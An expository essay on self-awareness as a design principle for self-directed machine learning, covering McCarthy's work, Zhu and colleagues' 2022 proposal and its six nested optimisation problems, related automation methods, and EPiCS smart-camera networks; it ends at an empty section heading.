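# Self-awareness as a design principle for machines that choose how they learn

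## What it means for a learning system to know itself and its surroundings

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that builds programs which improve through data or practice instead of following hand-written rules. People still make most of the decisions about how these programs learn. Zhu, Wang and Xie (2022), in *Self-directed Machine Learning*, list five: the task, the data, the model (the adjustable structure, today usually a neural network, that training changes), the training method, and the measure of success. In a program that reads handwritten digits, the task is to name the digit in a picture. The data are thousands of labelled pictures, the model is a network of a certain size, and the training method is a rule for adjusting the network after each mistake. The measure of success is the share of new digits the program names correctly.

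Some researchers propose letting the system make part of these decisions itself, using information about itself and its surroundings. Each decision requires different information. To pick useful practice pictures, the digit reader needs an estimate of which digits it misreads. To pick a bigger network, it needs figures for its memory and computing time, and to pick a training method, it needs some record of how fast it improved under the methods it has tried. Choosing a measure of success is harder, because whether reading a 1 as a 7 on a cheque is worse than the reverse depends on what the bank wants, which the program cannot learn from information about itself.

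### The basic terms

Six terms recur throughout this research.

- A self-model is the part of a system that predicts something about the system itself. Example: a component that estimates, before the digit reader answers, how likely the answer is to be wrong.
- A world-model is the part that predicts what happens in the system's environment, such as a robot's forecast that a cup will fall if the robot pushes it off the table.
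- Competence is the probability that a system, as it now is, succeeds at a given task. A reader that gets nine sevens in ten right has a competence of 0.9 on sevens.
- Learning progress is the change in competence, or in prediction error, over a stretch of training. If competence on eights rises from 0.60 to 0.75 over a thousand pictures, progress over that stretch is 0.15.
- A curriculum is the choice and order of the tasks or data a learner trains on, for instance neat print before hurried scrawl.
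- Metacognition is the monitoring and steering of one's own thinking or learning. A student does it when she notices that a word will not come back to her and returns to that page.

Competence and learning progress can lead a learner to practise different things. Suppose the reader's competence is 0.9 on sevens and no longer improving, 0.75 on eights and improving fast, and stuck near chance on smudges that nobody could read. It will spend its time on the smudges if it practises wherever its competence is lowest, but on eights if it follows learning progress.

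Metacognition is the most loosely used of the six. *Report on DARPA Workshop on Self-Aware Computer Systems* (Amir, Anderson and Chaudhri) explains that psychologists usually describe it as cognition on two levels. The object level does the work, such as memorising vocabulary, and the meta level checks the work and then stops it, restarts it or changes its strategy. The word is used even more loosely for language models (programs trained to predict and produce text). *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the research and found no agreed definition; many papers apply the word to a model that only reviews and revises its answer. The narrower, two-level sense is the useful one for a system that chooses how it learns, because monitoring does not improve learning if it never changes the next choice.

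In this line of work, "awareness" means information that a system holds and uses. A phone that dims its screen when the battery runs low is aware of its battery in this sense, and whether it feels like anything to be the phone is a separate question. Similarly, *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (McCarthy, 1995), by one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, defines a program's consciousness of self as its having certain kinds of facts about its own mental processes. John McCarthy revised the paper until 2002 and added a remark on qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as the look of red. He thought that if the philosophers who believe in qualia are right about them, robots could apparently do everything people do without having any. One can reject that and still use the definition, which requires only that a program have and use the relevant facts.

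### Where "internal" and "external" come from

The division of self-awareness into internal and external comes from *Insight* (2017), a book on people at work by Tasha Eurich, an organisational psychologist and executive coach. Internal self-awareness is a clear view of one's own values, aspirations, reactions and effect on others. External self-awareness is "knowing how other people see you" (Eurich, quoted in Fortune, 2017). Psychologists had made a similar distinction since the 1970s between private self-consciousness (attention to one's own thoughts and feelings) and public self-consciousness (attention to oneself as someone others observe).

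Eurich (2018), in *What Self-Awareness Really Is (and How to Cultivate It)*, reports ten investigations with nearly 5,000 participants. Her main finding is that there is "virtually no relationship" between the two kinds of self-awareness, knowing oneself and knowing how others see one. She also found that people who introspect more are less self-aware, and suggests that they invent explanations that feel true and then trust them. This is weak evidence about machines, because it concerns people, often managers, and her team was still writing up the results for an academic journal when the article appeared. But the findings are a reason not to assume that a system with good information about itself will also have good information about how others judge it, or that a fluent account of oneself is accurate.

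The word "external" then took on a broader meaning in machine learning. Zhu and colleagues credit the two types to "education science", though they cite *Insight* for this. They use external awareness to cover both how the outside world sees the machine, as in Eurich, and the machine's perception of the physical world, which Eurich's term leaves out.

A machine's internal awareness is the information it holds and uses about its own resources, abilities and learning. Its external awareness is the information it holds and uses about its environment and about how others see or grade it. These two kinds of external awareness need separate treatment because a system can have either without the other. One chemistry student may know the subject well but not how the examiner marks, while another may know little chemistry but have worked out that the examiner reads only the last line of each answer.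 Both have external awareness, but they will study very differently.

### When choosing one's own material helps

The case for letting machines direct their learning borrows from research on people. Malcolm Knowles, a theorist of adult education, gave the standard definition of self-directed learning in 1975. As Zhu and colleagues quote it, learners take the initiative in diagnosing what they need to learn, setting goals, finding resources, choosing strategies and evaluating the results. Four of these steps match the machine's choices fairly well, with goals corresponding to tasks, resources to data, strategies to training methods, and evaluation to the measure of success. The machine uses a self-model for the remaining step, diagnosis. Its choice of model has no human counterpart, because students cannot replace their brains. Knowles also wrote "with or without the assistance of others",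 so self-directed learning in his sense can include a teacher.

Zhu and colleagues also cite Knowles for the claim that self-directed learners learn more and better than those who wait for a teacher, which is too strong as a general claim. In *Self-Directed Learning*, Gureckis and Markant (2012) reviewed the evidence from psychology and machine learning and concluded that the benefit depends on what the learner already knows or believes.

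The clearest gain is in information. One example is learning the height above which people call a building a skyscraper. A learner given randomly chosen, labeled buildings needs a number of examples proportional to 1/e to find the threshold to within an error e. A learner who may ask about any height can repeatedly ask about the middle of the remaining range and discard the half that the answer rules out, which takes a number of questions proportional to log(1/e). For an error of a thousandth of the range, that is roughly ten questions instead of a thousand. Real problems are rarely this simple. In a typical learning curve that Gureckis and Markant reproduce, a program that asks about the cases it is least sure of needs a third as much training as one given random cases. People show a similar effect. In Gureckis and Markant's own 2010 experiment, participants who could choose which items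 to ask about learned new categories faster because they skipped the ones they could already classify with confidence.

Choosing has other effects in people, and not all of them carry over to programs. Experimenters isolate these effects with a "yoked" design, in which one person chooses what to see and a second person sees the same sequence without choosing. The chooser often still learns more. One reason is that choosers test the hypotheses they have in mind, while their partners may be considering different ones and so get less from the same data. Control over timing can also help. Markant, DuBrow and colleagues, in *Deconstructing the effect of self-directed study on episodic memory*, found across four experiments that memory improved even when the learner's only control was to press a button for the next item. They suggest that people use the button to line up the material with their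 own attention. A program whose attention does not wander would probably gain nothing from it. The advantage does not always appear in people, either. In *Self-controlled practice and nudging during structural learning of a novel control interface*, volunteers learned to steer a cursor with their upper bodies, and those who chose their own practice schedule did no better at test than those with a random one.

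Self-directed learning goes wrong when the learner misunderstands the problem. If the learner cannot represent the true answer, or considers it very unlikely, it asks uninformative questions and the answers don't correct its mistake. Gureckis and Markant conclude that choosing what to learn is likely to help when there is a great deal to learn and the learner represents the possibilities properly. This condition is hard to meet because learners that badly need to learn often have poor representations. They suggest that a teacher's examples can correct the early misconceptions, after which the learner can explore usefully alone.

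A mistaken self-model can lead a learner to study badly. Students tend to repeat an item many times in a row because the growing ease feels like learning, but they would remember it better if they spaced the repetitions out. A learner can also go wrong by always working on whatever is improving most per minute. Gureckis and Markant describe Son and Sethi's analysis of items with an S-shaped learning curve, where early effort brings almost no improvement and competence then climbs steeply. Such a learner will drop these items before the climb, and this is a problem for any system that chooses tasks only by recent learning progress.

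A learning system can assess itself well and still fail because it knows too little about its surroundings. In 1992 Lang and Baum built a digit reader that could draw new characters and ask a person to label them. It soon began to draw the cases it was least sure of, shapes halfway between a 3 and an 8. The person could not identify them either, and the resulting inconsistent labels disrupted the system's learning. The program's estimate of its own uncertainty worked, but the program had no model of the person who supplied the labels.

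### What a program might know about itself

McCarthy approached the matter as a designer: which facts about itself would help a robot do its work? McCarthy (1995), in *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, gives a list of things the robot should be able to observe or keep. Slightly condensed, it runs:

- its body, including the position of its limbs and the state of its power supply and communication channels;
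- whether it knows a particular fact, such as someone's telephone number, or could work it out;
- a journal of its past beliefs, observations and actions;
- its goals and how they are arranged;
- its intentions, so that it can ignore possibilities they rule out;
- how it arrived at its present beliefs, and why it does not hold some other belief;
- its whole mental state up to now, as an object it can reason about;
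- which goals it can currently achieve, and what choices of action it has.

A robot can show that it knows a telephone number by producing it. Showing that it does not know the number and cannot deduce it is harder, because the robot must establish that the number does not follow from its beliefs. Proving this would also prove that its beliefs are consistent, since anything follows from a contradiction, but by Gödel's theorem a sufficiently rich theory cannot prove its own consistency. McCarthy therefore settles for the conditional claim that if the robot's beliefs are consistent, the number does not follow from them. For everyday purposes, that is enough for the robot to look the number up.

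Many programs keep a stack of subgoals and work through it. McCarthy (1997) points out in *Todd Moody's Zombies* that such a program is aware of its goals only if it can also observe the stack and reason about it.

The list is a set of wishes from before modern machine learning. Its last item comes close to describing competence, but only as a yes or no, without a probability. No item measures learning progress, though a journal that recorded successes and failures would supply the numbers. McCarthy (2004), in *Notes on Self-Awareness*, comes nearer. He would like a theorem-proving program to notice that it is slow because it keeps proving equivalent lemmas. A program that noticed this could change its method. The same notes contrast a machine that knows it will notice a low battery with one that knows it might not, perhaps because a sensor is broken. The second machine knows that its own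 monitoring may be unreliable, so it can plan for a failure it might not detect.

McCarthy thought self-awareness was worth having in a program that keeps running, but of little use to one that computes a single answer and stops. He noted that the boundary of the self, which for a person is the skin, is somewhat arbitrary for a computer. In his slides *What Will Self-Aware Computer Systems Be?* (McCarthy, 2004), he observed that a program can simulate itself for any given number of steps but cannot in general determine whether it will ever stop.

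How much of the list a system needs varies, and a later field, self-aware computing, sorts systems by level. In their report on an April 2004 workshop held by the US defence research agency DARPA, Amir and colleagues distinguish self-monitoring from explicit self-awareness. An operating system monitors itself when it checks and adjusts its own processes for a purpose, without general reasoning. Explicit self-awareness requires a self-model in a form that the system's general reasoning can use. Even the simpler kind can help. The report describes programs that learn from rewards and normally recover slowly when the rewards suddenly change. They did much better once researchers added even a minimal loop that detected unmet expectations and responded to them.

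Early versions of KRAKEN, another system in the report, lacked such information. The company Cycorp built KRAKEN to fill a large knowledge base by asking people questions. The early versions had no representation of their own goals, so they could not decide whether a question served those goals. They also could not recognise that their questions might be annoying the user. Both the internal gap and the external one made the questions worse.

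### Three questions to ask of any case

The label "self-aware" covers everything from a battery gauge to McCarthy's robot, so it helps to ask what a system with that label models, what it uses that model to select, and what stays fixed from outside.

In a 1972 experiment recounted by Gureckis and Markant, Richard Atkinson had people learn 84 German–English word pairs. Some chose for themselves which pair to study next. For others, a computer used a mathematical model of the state of each word in the learner's memory to choose the pair most likely to add to the number permanently learned. Those who chose for themselves later recalled 58% of the words, and those who followed the computer recalled 79%. The computer used a model of the learner that the learner did not have, and its choices led to better recall than the learner's own, so access to oneself does not guarantee a better self-model.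 Atkinson set the 84 pairs, the final test and the aim of remembering as many words as possible, and neither the students nor the computer could change them.

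## The 2022 proposal for self-directed machine learning

Atkinson's computer used a model of the learner only to decide which word pair the learner should study next. Zhu and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and the University of California, San Diego, want a machine to have such a model of itself and use it to make all five of the decisions that people now make for it. They call this self-directed machine learning. Their 2022 paper describes what the machine should know, how each choice should depend on that knowledge, and a system of equations that links the choices. It includes two worked designs but no experiments, so readers can check only whether the scheme is complete and consistent.

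Goldman and Sloan (1994) had already used the name in learning theory, in *The Power of Self-Directed Learning*, for a learner that picks the order in which it sees examples. They proved that learning is less complex for such a learner than in the other commonly studied models in which a program predicts or asks questions. In robotics, *Intelligent Robot Manipulation Requires Self-Directed Learning* applies the term to robots that learn from their own experience as well as from demonstrations. Zhu and his co-authors use it more broadly than either paper does.

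### What the machine is supposed to know

Internal awareness has four parts in the proposal.

- Capacity, C, is the most the machine has of each resource. C1 might be its computing speed and C2 its memory.
- State, S, is what it has of each resource at the moment, so S2 would be the memory now free.
- The task graph, G_T, holds the learning tasks the machine knows of and the links between them. Answering questions about pictures, for example, builds on the tasks of representing pictures and representing text.
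- The strategies, Q, are the methods it can use to build models, train them and measure the results. Q also includes networks that have already been through training.

Each task in the graph has four entries: its conditions (T_C), its outputs (T_O), how to evaluate it (T_E) and the standard to reach (T_S). For the digit reader, the conditions might be small greyscale images and a memory limit, and the output might be the name of a digit. The evaluation might compare that output with the correct label, and the standard might be 99% accuracy. The entries come from COPES, a model of how students study, which stands for conditions, operations, products, evaluations and standards. The machine version omits operations, the things a student does while studying, presumably because Q covers them.

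External awareness starts from entities, V, the things in the world. The machine stores each entity in several forms, so a cup could be stored as a word, a picture and a sound. Relations, R, link the entities. The machine starts with some basic relations, builds new ones from them, and keeps those that are statistically significant. For example, applying "is father of" twice gives "is grandfather of". Entities and relations make up two knowledge graphs, one for common sense (G_C) and one for the field the machine works in (G_D), which are jointly written G_K. ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts, could supply the initial common-sense knowledge.

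Zhu and colleagues then represent self-awareness as a whole by the list MA = {C, S, G_K, G_T, Q} and describe it as a central controller for the learning process. After each round of learning, the results update the state, the links between tasks and the domain knowledge. Zhu and colleagues require that these updates not erase what the machine already knew, and that internal and external awareness change together, but they give no procedure for meeting either requirement.

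The list contains little about skill. The proposal describes state as including the machine's "current ability", but each entry of S is only the present value of an entry of C, and the examples given are speed and memory. Two digit-recognition systems on identical computers would have the same C and S even if one read 99% of digits correctly and the other 60%. Skill could be represented by the trained networks in Q, or by O, a record of past evaluation results that the machine consults when it makes its choices but that is not part of MA. Neither is a prediction. The proposal therefore has no symbol for competence or learning progress, although a dated series of results would be enough to estimate both.

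External awareness has a similar gap. Its definition includes how the outside world sees the machine, but V, R and G_K describe only the world. One could add the people who grade the machine as entities and "marks the work of" as a relation, but the proposal does not. Lang and Baum's digit reader lacked this kind of information about its human labeller.

### The five choices

The machine starts with an ultimate goal, T∗, described by the same four entries as any other task. A function f_T(T∗, G_T, C, S, O) takes the goal, the task graph, the capacity, the state and past results, and returns a sequence of tasks, possibly with repeats. The authors compare this with cooking a large meal, which a person would divide into buying the ingredients, preparing them, cooking and seasoning. They suggest that f_T could work by similarity, matching the inputs, outputs, metrics and past results of different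 tasks. They also remark that people attend to the subtask they do worst, because this improves the overall result most. This rule would lead the digit reader to focus on the unreadable smudges.

The machine then picks a dataset for each task. The function that picks it takes both the task and the ultimate goal as inputs, so the machine can discard examples that suit the task but not the goal. For example, if the goal is to read cheques, the program may learn digits from photographs of house numbers without learning much about ink on paper.

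The choice of model depends on the task, its data, the capacity, the state and past results. The choice of training method depends on the tasks, the models and all of MA, including the list of available methods in Q.

The proposal defines no function for the measure of success. Zhu and colleagues note that even researchers are often unsure which measure suits which circumstances, and that different measures lead training in different directions. They expect the machine to pick from a large set of candidates or develop new ones, but they don't say what it would base the decision on.

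### Six nested problems

The equations express most of this as a stack of optimisation problems. Each problem has a loss, a number that is lower for better options, and its solution, marked with a star, is the option with the lowest loss ("argmin" in the formulas below). Suppose the application is reading cheques for a bank, and the candidate tasks include straightening the scan, cutting the amount into single digits, naming each digit and reading the amount in words.

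1. The machine constructs its self-awareness, B, by solving B∗ = argmin L_sac(B, M). M stands for meta-parameters, adjustable quantities that stay fixed until level six. B∗ goes to level two.
2. The machine selects tasks: tasks∗ = argmin L_ts(candidates, tasks, E, B∗). E is a written description of the application. The solution is a subset of the candidates, arranged as a directed acyclic graph, a diagram of arrows without loops that shows which task depends on which. For cheques, cutting out the digits would come before naming them.
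3. For each selected task the machine makes two choices side by side. It selects training examples, data∗ = argmin L_ds(all data, data), and it selects a network structure and its settings, model∗ = argmin L_ms(model, task).
4. The machine picks an optimiser, the rule for adjusting a network's weights during training: optimiser∗ = argmin L_os(optimiser, model∗, data∗).
5. The machine trains the network. It finds weights∗ = argmin L_wt(weights, model∗, data∗, optimiser∗).
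6. The machine tests the trained networks on a validation set, F, of examples kept out of training, and changes M so as to reduce the validation loss L_val(weights∗, F).

Now suppose the finished system misreads one amount in ten on the validation cheques. Level six adjusts M. Since M appears directly only in L_sac, the adjustment affects the other choices only through B. A new M gives a different B, which may lead to different tasks, and so to different data, networks and optimisers. The machine then trains and tests again.

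This is the only path in the equations by which experience can improve self-awareness, and it does not optimize for accuracy. L_sac depends only on B and M. It includes no measurement or test score against which the machine could check B, and the proposal never specifies its form. The validation loss at the end of the path constrains B, but that loss falls whenever B leads to better choices of task, whether or not B is true. A machine that badly underestimated its own memory could keep the error indefinitely if the error led it to useful tasks.

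### What solving it would cost

Ten candidate tasks have 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 non-empty subsets. The machine must also arrange each subset into a graph. Three tasks can be arranged in 25 ways, and ten tasks in about 4 × 10¹⁸ ways.

Level two takes more computation than it seems to. L_ts scores a subset before any training, but checking whether the score is right requires training and testing the networks. At an hour per subset, trying all 1,023 would take six weeks, even with only one arrangement for each. Zhu and his co-authors also list eleven candidate optimisers, and trying every subset with each of them would take about fifteen months.

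The equations would avoid most of this work only by treating tasks as independent. Level five trains each task's network separately, using only that task's data, structure and optimiser, so ten training runs would cover every subset, leaving only the testing. But then the order of the tasks would not affect training, and learning to represent pictures would not help a machine answer questions about them. Such help is the reason for having a task graph, so a realistic version would have to let the training runs affect each other, and the machine would again have to judge subsets one by one.

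Choosing data is an even larger search, since a task with a thousand examples has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible subsets, a number with 302 digits. To make this search manageable, the worked designs use a network that gives each example a weight between 0 and 1, and examples with weights near 0 drop out. The machine can improve these weights in small steps, which it cannot do with an all-or-nothing choice. The proposal includes no comparable method for choosing tasks and no algorithm for solving the six levels together.

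### Where the equations fall short of the text

The text and the equations also disagree about what each choice depends on.

| Choice | Inputs according to the text | Inputs in the equations |
|---|---|---|
| Task | goal, task graph, capacity, state, past results | candidate tasks, description of the application, self-awareness |
| Data | goal, task, capacity, state, past results | the task's full data |
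| Model | task, data, capacity, state, past results | task |
| Training method | tasks, models, all of self-awareness | model, data |
| Measure of success | none named | no equation |

In the proposal's text, self-awareness guides every choice, but in its equations it directly affects only the choice of tasks and influences later choices only through the tasks selected. A phone and a data centre that had selected the same task would therefore choose the same network for it, unless someone had written the phone's memory limit into the task's conditions. The choice of network also does not depend on the selected data, although the text says it should, so a machine with two hundred examples would choose the same network structure for the same task as one with two million.

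These gaps look fixable by adding B∗ to the losses at levels three and four and moving the choice of model below the choice of data. The equations would then match the text, but they would be harder to solve.

The missing level for the measure of success is a different kind of problem, because people supply both L_val and the validation set F, and it is hard to see how the scheme could work without their input. If level six could change the measure as well as M, it would get the lowest loss by choosing a measure that counts every answer as perfect. The machine could instead choose between measures by some further standard, such as how much money the bank loses on misread cheques, but then someone has to supply that standard. At least one measure therefore has to come from outside the optimisation, and the machine can evaluate itself "in a self-directed way", as the text intends, only at the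 levels below that measure.

### Two designs on paper

The first worked design is for a search-and-rescue robot that should use what it knows about opening a door to work out how to open a window. The robot runs on programs in a planning language, which list actions with their preconditions and effects. Human experts currently write a new program for every job. The robot is meant to write its own by analogy, in three steps.

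The first step builds a graph that connects analogous jobs. Experts draw a small graph, and a network learns to extend it using the robotics literature. In training, the network receives part of the experts' graph along with relevant paragraphs and reconstructs the rest. Its score depends on how many changes would turn its answer into the original. The second step attaches programs from the literature to the jobs. Comparing every program with every job in full would be slow, so networks give each program and job a short binary code, and the robot matches them by counting the positions in which two codes differ. In the third step, the robot receives a new job, looks up the job's neighbours in the graph and generates a program from the neighbours' programs.

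The second design, which also has three tasks, is for a system that writes computer programs from descriptions of what they should do. In the first task, a network turns a description into a program. The second gives the network more practice than the available pairs of descriptions and programs allow. The designers take existing programs from GitHub, damage them in stages by removing, inserting or swapping parts, and train the network to reverse the damage stage by stage. In the third task, another component revises programs that contain errors of meaning. It picks some statements from the program, picks a rule of inference to apply to them, adds the resulting statement, and decides whether to continue. The system receives a penalty whenever it picks a rule that does not fit the statements.

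These designs are detailed and sensible for their time, but the machine directs very little in them. The authors chose the three tasks listed under "self task selection" and give no larger set from which the machine could choose. They also name the kind of network for each task and leave the machine to decide details such as its architecture or the length of the codes. They list the eleven optimisers and eight measures of success, including accuracy and BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a generated text shares with a reference text. Both designs use the same lists, which include no measure specific to the job, such as whether the window opened.

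Neither design uses self-awareness. None of the decisions depend on capacity, state or the knowledge graphs, and one could build the rescue robot as described without giving it a model of itself. The paper also suggests other uses, including story writing, video captions and chatbots. It says the challenges of video dialogue "could be easily coped with" but provides nothing to support this.

### What the proposal adds to older methods

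The paper is more useful as an outline of the decisions. People who train networks know that these decisions depend on each other. A larger network usually needs more data, a slow training method may rule out the larger network, and the best choice of practice tasks changes once the network can do some of them. A system that makes these choices one at a time can end up with a network too large for its data. Most earlier research automated one or two of the choices and held the rest fixed. Zhu and colleagues put all of them into one scheme and show which would have to be made before others, so it is easy to see what any partial method assumes.

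Curriculum learning covers the choice and order of data. In its original form, people decide which examples are easy, such as short sentences, and the program trains on those before the hard ones. In a variant called self-paced learning, the program measures difficulty by its own current loss on each example, which amounts to a very simple self-model. Hard example mining also uses the loss but does the opposite, giving most weight to the examples where it is highest. Both methods have had successes, which suggests that current loss on an example is not enough to decide whether to practise it. Automatic curriculum methods learn the weights instead. A common version trains a second program to set them, and rewards it when, say, the first program's validation results improve. The second program takes into account the current state of the network being trained, so it has information about skill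 that the C and S of the 2022 proposal lack.

Meta-learning mostly concerns the training method. People supply many related tasks, and the system learns each one from part of its data and tests itself on another part. It uses the test results to improve something it carries over to the next task, such as a network's starting weights or the rule for changing them.

Automated machine learning, or AutoML, chooses the structure of a network and settings such as the size of its training steps. According to *ML-Master* (2025), AutoML research before large language models dealt mainly with preparing data, selecting models and tuning parameters. People still set the task and the measure of success. In *Simulating learning methodology (SLeM)*, Xu, Shu and Meng (2024) approach the automation of machine learning by listing the assumptions that conventional machine learning fixes before anyone has looked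 at the problem, including the loss and the range of possible models. A more automatic system might learn to set these for itself.

### What has been built since

No system seems to have solved all six levels yet. *自主机器学习* ("Autonomous machine learning"), a 2025 Chinese-language article from Tsinghua University, presents a very similar idea, in which a machine selects data, adapts its model and switches tasks in response to its environment and its own current state. Like the 2022 proposal, it is a concept with case studies.

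The working systems have two levels. They belong to auxiliary learning, which *Generating Auxiliary Tasks with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines as training on one main task together with others whose only purpose is to improve performance on it. *Temporally Correlated Task Scheduling for Sequence Learning* (2020), which predates the proposal, describes one such system. If the main task is to forecast tomorrow's share price, forecasts for later days can serve as auxiliary tasks. A scheduler chooses the task for each training example based on that example and the current state of the network. At the lower level, the network learns from the chosen tasks. At the upper level, the scheduler is trained to improve the network's validation performance on the main task. This is a smaller version of the six-level scheme's feedback loop, except that the scheduler's choice depends directly on the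 network's current state.

Zhu and Wang, two of the proposal's three authors, helped build systems of this kind. *Auxiliary Learning with Joint Task and Data Scheduling* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a trained scheduler that weighs tasks and individual examples together, since some examples of a generally useful task may be worthless or wrongly labelled. It outperformed earlier methods, including in tests with deliberately corrupted labels. The system makes two of the five choices jointly, as the proposal recommends, though people still supply the main and auxiliary tasks.

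A year later, the group moved from selecting tasks to generating them. In *Joint Data-Task Generation for Auxiliary Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues built a generator that mixes the internal representations of existing examples into new ones and creates labels for them. The upper level adjusts the generator to reduce the validation loss on the main task. This requires calculating how a small change in the generator would alter the fully trained network, and how that would alter the loss. Computing this exactly requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every weight in the network, which is usually infeasible, so the researchers approximate the inverse with the first four terms of a series. They also had to add a penalty to keep the generator from producing unvaried labels. The system outperformed existing methods, most clearly when the hand-picked auxiliary tasks were unhelpful.

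Even this approximation requires that small changes in the generator produce small changes in the network. Choosing a subset of tasks does not meet this requirement, because each task is either in the subset or out of it. Researchers also still simplify the two-level problem. For outlining organs in medical images, *Deep Auxiliary Learning via Bilevel Feature Optimization for Label-Efficient Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) uses four auxiliary tasks chosen beforehand and evaluates their effect on the main task after only one auxiliary training step. Since two smooth levels still need such shortcuts, a practical method for six levels that include all-or-nothing choices is far off.

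Other research pursues the same goal without the equations. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey of robots that improve after deployment, ranks methods of improvement by autonomy. Robots that create their own tasks and data rank highest, above those that only learn, adapt or optimise. Language-model agents such as *MLEvolve* (2026) now write and revise entire training programs, but they are usually given the measure of success along with the task, as is the agent in *AceGRPO* (2026).

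One recent experiment does address a choice near the top of the scheme, which is what to learn from a given set of data. Gould and Paheding (2026), in *Self-Directed Task Identification*, call existing work on the problem "largely theoretical", citing a 2022 article by Zhu, Wang and Xie. They took 17 datasets, separated each from its column of correct answers, and had a program work out which column belonged to which dataset. The program trains a single artificial neuron on each of the 17 × 17 = 289 combinations for a few dozen steps at most. Answers that belong to the data are easier to learn, so for each dataset it picks the column with the lowest loss. It repeats this with different random settings and chooses the most frequent pick. Under good conditions (at least 500 records, at least 10 repetitions and 30 training steps in each), it reached an average F1 score, a measure of accuracy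 from 0 to 1, of 0.99. Simple statistical measures of association scored 0.84.

The result is strong but narrow. The program matches datasets to answers that people had already prepared, it cannot report that the right column is missing, and 20 datasets would already mean 400 combinations. Its only information about its own abilities is the losses of its small networks. Relying on the lowest loss also causes errors with columns that are almost all zeros. A network can fit such a column by always answering zero, so the program may match the column to an unrelated dataset.

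## Self-aware computing: defining awareness by what a system knows

Some years before the 2022 proposal, computer engineers had defined self-awareness for machines and built systems that fit the definition. They wanted large computer systems to run without constant supervision. IBM had proposed autonomic computing, in which computers manage themselves to meet objectives that people set. Researchers came to accept that a system can manage itself competently only if it has models of how its actions would affect itself and its surroundings, according to Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre that held a seminar on the subject.

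One detailed set of definitions comes from EPiCS, a research project funded by the European Union. In *The Handbook of Engineering Self-Aware and Self-Expressive Systems*, Chen, Faniyi and colleagues (2014) apply the definitions to a "node", which can be a whole computer, a program or any other part that an engineer treats as a unit. Private self-awareness is a node's knowledge of what is inside it, such as its free memory. Public self-awareness is its knowledge of what is outside it, from its own perspective. Two cameras in one room differ in public self-awareness because they see different parts of the room. The two terms correspond closely to internal and external awareness.

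Public self-awareness originally had a narrower meaning. Gill's *Comparison of Self-Aware and Organic Computing Systems* (2018) reports a 2011 working definition that required a node to know enough about its environment to determine how other parts of the system perceive it. The 2014 version requires only knowledge of something external, so a node can meet it without knowing how others perceive it. Eurich's "external self-awareness" later broadened in the same way.

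### Five levels and self-expression

Chen and colleagues distinguish five levels of self-awareness, which Gill traces to the psychologist Ulric Neisser.

- Stimulus-awareness is knowledge of the signals that reach the node now. The node cannot tell where they come from and knows nothing of past or future ones.
- Interaction-awareness is knowledge that these signals and the node's own actions are part of exchanges with other nodes or the environment. The node can learn, for example, that a certain message usually brings a reply.
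- Time-awareness is knowledge of the past or the likely future, such as a memory or a forecast.
- Goal-awareness is knowledge of current goals, preferences and constraints.
- Meta-self-awareness is knowledge of which kinds of awareness the node has and how elaborate each one is.

The node must be able to reason about its goals, so a goal that exists only in the designer's plan does not count. McCarthy set the same requirement for programs that work through a stack of subgoals.

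"Levels" is slightly misleading, since only stimulus-awareness is a prerequisite for the rest. Engineers can combine the others as the job requires. Chen and colleagues give the example of mobile devices that synchronise a rhythm. Each device receives updates from the others and adjusts its timing to suit its goal, but it is not interaction-aware, because it does not know whether an update came from another device or was just noise.

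The definitions separate all this knowledge from self-expression, the behaviour a node bases on it. An engineer can therefore change what a node does without changing what it knows. But the separation also means knowledge counts as self-awareness even if the node never uses it to act, which is a weaker requirement than holding and using information.

### Cameras that trade the people they track

The EPiCS researchers tried out the definitions on networks of smart cameras, which analyse their own images. Esterle, Lewis and colleagues describe the system in detail in *Socio-Economic Vision Graph Generation and Handover in Distributed Smart Camera Networks*. An operator marks a person to follow, and one camera at a time is responsible for tracking that person. When the person walks out of that camera's view, another has to take over. The network has no central computer, and the cameras start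 without a map of which views adjoin each other.

At the level of stimulus-awareness, a camera detects and tracks people in its image. Its goal-awareness consists of a formula for its own utility, together with a running measure of its performance:

U = Σ (c × v × φ) − p + r

The sum covers every person the camera is responsible for. For each person, c is the camera's confidence that it has identified them and v is how visible they are, both between 0 and 1. The variable φ is 1 if the camera is trying to track the person and 0 otherwise. The last two terms are payments the camera has made (p) and received (r) in an artificial currency.

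Cameras decide by auction which of them will track a person. Suppose a woman is near the edge of camera A's view, and tracking her is worth only 0.1 to A. A invites bids, and cameras B and C, which can also see her, bid 0.6 and 0.4. B wins but pays the second-highest bid, 0.4. For that moment, A gains 0.4 instead of 0.1, and B gains 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Under this rule, a camera does best by bidding what tracking the person is worth to it, so it does not need to learn bidding tactics. The rule does not protect against honest mistakes, since a camera that confuses a stranger with the woman may bid high and win.

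Interaction-awareness covers the invitations, bids and handovers. Time-awareness is a record of past sales. Each camera stores the strength of its link to every other camera, starting at zero. At each step it multiplies every strength by 0.995 and adds 1 to its link with any camera it has just made a sale to. On the real cameras, which updated ten times a second, an unused link lost half its strength in about 14 seconds. Strong links therefore show where people have recently been going.

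The camera uses the links to decide which cameras to invite to an auction. It can broadcast to every camera, which requires the most messages and makes every camera search its image. Under a "step" policy, it always invites cameras whose link strength is above 0.1 and occasionally invites others. Under a "smooth" policy, the chance of an invitation is (1 + the link's strength) / (1 + the strongest link's strength). If the strongest link is 4, a camera that has never bought anything still has a one in five chance. With each of these three policies, a camera can hold auctions constantly ("active") or only when someone is about to leave its view ("passive"), which gives six strategies in total.

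In simple simulations, the passive strategies cut communication by about 75% compared with constant broadcasting, while tracking performance fell by 20%. With five real cameras following one person in a laboratory, they cut communication by 40–45%, and performance fell by 10–15%. The learned links did badly in a simulation with 36 randomly placed cameras, where passive broadcasting achieved about 65% more utility than the passive step policy with only about 25% more communication. Esterle and colleagues explain that some links grew very strong early on, and the cameras then stopped considering other partners. Gureckis and Markant's self-directed learners get stuck on early misconceptions in the same way.

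The links were most useful when the network changed. In simulations where a camera failed or a new one joined, networks that kept learning their links did 10–20% better than networks with a fixed map. Chen and colleagues also moved a camera partway through a run and found that the fixed-map network lost utility while the learning network's utility stayed high. They call the fixed-map network "non-self-aware", but its cameras still detected people and communicated with their neighbours. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of keeping one model up to date and is little evidence about the other levels.

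### Deciding whether awareness is worth its cost

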